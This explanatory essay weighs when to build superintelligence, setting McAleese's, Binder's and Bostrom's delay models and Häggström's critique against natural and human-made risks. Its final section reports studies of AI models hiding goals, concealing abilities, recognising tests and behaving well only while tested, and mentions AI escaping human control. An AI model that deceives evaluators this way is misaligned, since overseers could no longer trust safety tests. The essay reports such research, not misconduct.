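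Permanent tyranny is itself an existential catastrophe. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 for the century. Suppose surveillance eliminated that risk entirely, and tyranny would be as bad as extinction. Surveillance would then reduce total existential risk only if it added less than about a 1 in 3,000 chance of permanent tyranny each year. The case for surveillance is weaker if humanity could recover from most of the disasters it prevents.

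Bostrom replies that engineers could design the system so that several independent bodies had to approve each use and officials saw only the information they needed. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one that a frightened government would otherwise start in a crisis. But a government that holds these powers has a reason to keep them after the danger has passed.

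Critics also point to alternatives such as cheap vaccines and protective equipment. Bostrom would agree that good enough protection closes a vulnerability. He and his critics disagree about whether such protection will exist for every black ball, and whether it will be in place in time. He suggests starting with limited measures that carry much less risk of tyranny, such as closer oversight of certain laboratories.

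### Several aligned AIs and rival powers

The discussion so far has assumed an AI that serves humanity as a whole. In practice, governments and companies may each have an AI that faithfully serves them. Nielsen expects this unless one organisation becomes totally dominant. He thinks conflicts between these AIs' owners could be disastrous without forms of governance that hardly exist today.

Perfect alignment would not prevent war between two countries that each have their own AI. Suppose a country would suffer 100 units of harm if it were attacked first, 20 if it attacked first, and none if there were peace. A leader who wants to minimise the country's expected harm should attack if the chance that the rival will attack is above 20%. If an AI designs weapons that reduce the harm from attacking first to 5 units, that threshold falls to 5%. The rival's leader can make the same calculation,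 which gives each side more reason to fear the other. War becomes more likely even though both AIs do exactly what their owners ask.

AI could also reduce the risk of war between two rival countries. It could help them build weapons that survive a first strike, which makes attacking less attractive, and carry out reliable inspections, which reduce the fear of a surprise attack. Neither country wants to be destroyed, so both would have an interest in an agreement, and their AIs could help them find one. But a government may prefer a small risk of war to losing its advantage, and its AI would help it act on that preference.

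A single AI that no rival could challenge would remove the danger of war between AIs. The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes suggested to Nielsen that alignment would be the main goal in this case. Nielsen still considered it a secondary goal and expected companies to supply plenty of alignment research. The AI's owners could still use it to rule everyone else permanently.

Shared control lies between these extremes. Several governments could own the AI jointly, and each could veto its use as a weapon. But a veto could also block the response to a fast-moving pandemic, so the governments would need to agree on emergency powers in advance, as they would for deflecting a comet. Nielsen suggests studying why the US armed forces have never carried out a coup despite their enormous power.

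## Whether natural hazards are a reason to build superintelligence sooner

If an aligned superintelligence would protect humanity from supervolcanoes and comets, every year without one leaves people exposed to them. Some people use this as an argument against slowing AI down. But a year's delay also gives researchers another year to make AI safe, which may be worth far more than a year of protection from natural hazards.

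### What a year's delay costs and gains

To compare the two effects, McAleese first estimated the chance that a superintelligence built in 2022 would cause an existential catastrophe. He thought it might be 90% or higher if nobody had ever worked on alignment. He took Ord's estimate of 10% for the century as the lower limit, because it already assumes a great deal of future safety work, and settled on 50%. He then guessed that researchers would need about 50 years to solve alignment and would make steady progress, so the risk would fall by one percentage point a year.

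| Source of risk | Effect of a one-year delay, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI | −1 |
| Natural hazards | +0.0001 |
| All state risks, including natural hazards, nuclear war and climate change | +0.003 |

The last two rows come from Ord's figures. McAleese concluded that delay would be wise if state risks were the only other danger, and he thought humanity could wait 1,000 years without state risk building up significantly. On his figures, that wait would add about 3 percentage points of risk, only 0.1 of them from natural hazards.

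McAleese acknowledged that the starting risk, the rate of progress and the assumption of steady progress are all guesses, but argued that they only had to be right to within a factor of ten, because the risks differ by much more than that. For natural hazards, the result reverses only if research lowers AI risk 10,000 times more slowly than he guessed, in which case solving alignment would take half a million years. For all state risks together, progress would have to be about 300 times slower, and solving alignment would take about 16,000 years.

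An error in Ord's figure for natural risk would not change the result either. At the strictest threshold, humanity's survival record is consistent with an extinction rate of up to 1 in 14,000 a year, or 0.007 percentage points, which is still 140 times smaller than the gain from a year of research.

A more serious possibility is that delay would not make AI safer. McAleese worried about a "hardware overhang", in which computer chips keep getting cheaper while nobody builds a superintelligence. More organisations could then afford to build one later, including some too small to have a safety team. A war could also end cooperation between countries and make them less careful. But people might use the time to raise a generation of genetically enhanced researchers, who he thought could help alignment more than AI development.

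If delay made AI more dangerous, because of cheap chips or war, building it sooner could be the right choice. The extra 0.0001 points of natural risk would add almost nothing to the case for doing so.

### A rule for when to stop waiting

McAleese's comparison covers a single year. Bostrom cites a simple model, published by Damon Binder in 2021, that gives a rule for how long to keep waiting. It assumes that a launch either destroys humanity's future or ends all further existential risk, so it presupposes the strong claim.

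Let S be the chance that humanity survives every other danger until the launch, and p the chance that the launch is safe. The chance of a good outcome is

S × p.

Waiting another year multiplies S by (1 − λ), where λ is the annual background risk, and multiplies p by (1 + g), where g is the proportional gain in the chance of a safe launch. The product rises if (1 + g)(1 − λ) is greater than 1. For small numbers, this means that waiting is worthwhile as long as

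g > λ.

McAleese guesses that a year's work raises the chance of a safe launch from 50% to 51%. This is a proportional gain of 2%, which is 20,000 times the natural risk of one in a million. The case for waiting is slightly stronger under the rule than in his own comparison, because a catastrophe before the launch destroys only a 50% chance of success rather than a certain success.

Steady progress probably cannot continue until the risk reaches zero. Suppose instead that AI risk, r, falls by a fixed fraction k of itself each year, so that each year's improvement is smaller than the last. The annual gain in p is then kr, the proportional gain is kr/(1 − r), and setting this equal to λ gives the risk at which people should stop waiting:

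r = λ / (k + λ).

If k is 10% and natural hazards are the only background risk, people should wait until the risk from AI has fallen to about 1 in 100,000. If the risk from AI starts at 50%, reaching that level would take roughly a century.

In this model, if AI could never become safer, g would be zero, and even a natural risk of one in a million a year would justify launching immediately with a 50% chance of disaster. This is because the model assigns value only to permanent survival. Under a constant background risk, humanity is certain to die out eventually, so any chance of permanent safety is better than waiting. Someone who also values the million years humanity could expect to survive while waiting could reject this gamble. Someone who thinks the AI would reduce natural risk but not eliminate it could also reject it, because humanity would still die out eventually after a safe launch.

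Safety research can also backfire in this model. A government that sees a 1% annual chance of its own destruction would launch once AI risk fell to about 9%, long before the rest of humanity should. If a new technique lowered the risk from 12% to 8%, that government might launch immediately instead of waiting.

### Which dangerous technology comes first

A large asteroid is as likely to hit the Earth in the year before a superintelligence is built as in the year after, and the same is true of other natural hazards. New technologies are different, because humanity may be able to choose which of their risks to face first.

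Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics, unforeseen human-made risks and other human-made risks add up to about 8% for the century, close to his 10% for AI. McAleese therefore considered these non-AI risks the strongest argument for building superintelligence sooner. Bostrom made the same argument about nanotechnology in 2003, saying that an aligned AI that comes first could help with the dangers that follow.

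On Ord's numbers, the total risk is 1 − (0.92 × 0.90), or about 17%, if the other technologies come first, and 10% if AI comes first and an aligned AI removes the other risks completely. But reaching superintelligence first may mean rushing, and by McAleese's estimate each lost year of alignment research adds one percentage point of risk. Bringing AI forward by about seven years would therefore cancel the benefit. If the AI only halved the other risks, less than four years would be enough.

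If the risk from other technologies is spread evenly over the century, it comes to about 0.08 percentage points a year, so a year of alignment research that lowers risk by a full point still removes more risk than the delay adds. But it now removes only about 12 times as much, instead of 10,000 times, and McAleese's guess about alignment could easily be wrong by that much. The risk is also unlikely to be spread evenly. If a cheap way to make pandemic viruses were about to appear, waiting one more year could expose humanity to most of the danger at once.

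McAleese did not reach a firm conclusion. He thought speeding up AI might lower total risk if the danger from other technologies was growing or was greater than the danger from AI, but that delay would be better if the danger from other technologies was low or shrinking. He leaned towards an extra year of delay, though not hundreds of years, because he considered AI probably the largest single risk.

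McAleese's preferred alternative was differential technological development, Bostrom's proposal to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. This can change the order in which technologies arrive without taking time away from alignment research. For example, governments could restrict the riskiest work on viruses while paying for better vaccines, and leave superintelligence until later. The approach requires countries to cooperate, which McAleese admitted might be difficult. A country that expected its rivals to cheat would have little reason to hold back.

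Protection against natural hazards needs much less cooperation, and much of it doesn't need a superintelligence. Asteroid surveys have already ruled out most of the risk from large asteroids, and any country can store food. McAleese noted that reducing other existential risks would make it safer to delay AI. People worried about supervolcanoes can therefore support food reserves now without accepting a greater risk from AI.

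### Bostrom's case for haste

Bostrom's 2026 paper contains a much stronger argument for building superintelligence soon, but the argument has little to do with natural catastrophes. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have an operation that might kill them, when the disease will kill them if they go untreated.

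His simplest model has only two options, launching a superintelligence now or never. Without one, he assumes that the average person has about 40 years left to live. With one, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and at that rate the average person would live another 1,400 years or so. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

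(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Bostrom thinks 1,400 years is conservative, since a superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. If it could add only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33%.

By the same inequality, natural catastrophes are only a weak reason to build superintelligence sooner. A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to an annual risk of death of about 2.5%, which is 25,000 times the natural extinction risk. If a superintelligence removed natural hazards but did nothing about ageing or disease, average life expectancy would rise by about 14 hours, and the highest acceptable chance of killing everyone would be about 1 in 25,000.

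Bostrom also considered when to launch, using a model much like Binder's. The main difference is that the background risk is each person's own chance of dying. The table applies the formula above to three kinds of background risk, assuming that AI risk starts at 50% and falls each year by 10% of its current value.

| Background risk | Size per year | AI risk at which to launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
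| Natural extinction | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 100 years |
| All existential risks other than AI, on Ord's figures | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1% | nearly 40 years |
| An average person's death from any cause | 1 in 40 | 19% | about 9 years |

Bostrom's own result for the last case is a wait of 9.4 years. If AI risk started at 20%, he would wait only eight months. If it started at 50% but fell by just 1% of its current level each year, he would launch at once, because the deaths during any delay would outweigh the gain in safety.

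He doubts that safety will improve at a constant rate. Researchers may learn fastest just after they build a system capable of superintelligence and before they release it, because they can then study that system instead of weaker predecessors. He therefore suggests moving quickly until such a system exists and then pausing, usually for months or a few years. In one of his scenarios, with an initial risk of 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years.

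He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects, and a temporary ban might become permanent. For these reasons he does not recommend any particular policy.

### Whose lives count

Bostrom's results depend on counting only people who are already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting approach. The harm of extinction then includes the remaining years that eight billion people would lose, but not the loss of every later generation. Bostrom left an analysis that includes future people for another paper, but noted that he had argued in 2003 that, if they are included, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk.

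The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) criticized this choice in *Full speed ahead!*. He found it strange because Bostrom's earlier work had helped make the far future a serious moral concern. He also suspected that Bostrom could use this restriction as an excuse, telling any critic that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Politicians and AI companies might still treat the results as advice.

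Häggström thought the model misrepresents even people alive today, because it measures how long and how well they live but mostly ignores what they want. He cares about future generations, for example, and the calculation leaves that out. He also doubted that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of everyone being killed in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000.

Häggström's last objection was that Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. Nobody could opt out of a superintelligence the way a patient can refuse an operation. He accepted that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, and asked instead for the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

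In the comments on the forum version of Bostrom's paper, one reader argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago as a result. Another pointed out that the paper's model leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under a few powerful people who control the AI.

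Bostrom replied that he regards the person-affecting view as only one part of a more complicated morality, and thinks philosophers can learn something by studying the parts separately. He also argued that governments already come closer to serving their living citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever exist. A commenter who agreed with him cited a survey in which most people, when asked directly, did not consider human extinction uniquely bad.

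The critics are right that most people care at least somewhat about what happens after they die, and few would be indifferent to extinction even if it were painless. Bostrom's defence is reasonable for a philosophical exercise, but it means the 97% limit cannot guide a decision by itself. Giving future generations even a modest weight could lower the limit a lot. If future people counted as much as those alive now, the second row of the table would be a better guide than the third.

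An exchange with a reader supports the view that Bostrom's result depends mainly on ageing. The reader suggested preserving people at very low temperatures so that later doctors could revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in this field, or in anti-ageing medicine, would be a reason to wait longer for superintelligence. Better protection against asteroids would hardly change his answer.

### Measuring the risk from AI

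Every version of the timing rule requires an estimate of how dangerous AI is and how quickly it is becoming safer. Nobody can yet measure either with confidence, even for existing systems.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is one of the most detailed attempts to assess whether AI models have hidden goals. It argues that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe hidden goals that affect their behaviour everywhere, but lists several reasons why this could be wrong. For example, the models might conceal their abilities better, or recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

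In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was probably low as of July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

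Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Anthropic shared much more data for a second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the risk that AI will speed up its own development. This review also accepts that catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the July models had already passed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

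These findings are only mildly reassuring about superintelligence. A model that is safe because it cannot do much harm may stop being safe as it becomes more capable. The AI researcher Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but she thinks it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or only taught them to pass the tests.

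Bostrom's case for safety tests is weaker if a dangerous system can recognise a test and behave well until it is over. He showed that tests are valuable because developers can launch early if a system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, but a run of passes from such a system could lead them to launch too soon.

If natural hazards are the only background risk, the timing rules imply that people should wait until the chance of an AI catastrophe is about 1 in 100,000, and no existing test could confirm a figure that low. Spending 20 years on better tests would add only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of a natural catastrophe. At the present death rate, however, more than a billion people would die during those years, mostly from disease and old age, and an aligned superintelligence might have saved many of them.

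Tests are also useful only if companies act on the results. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes a critic's objection that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. But Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in 2026, so companies sometimes accept a delay.
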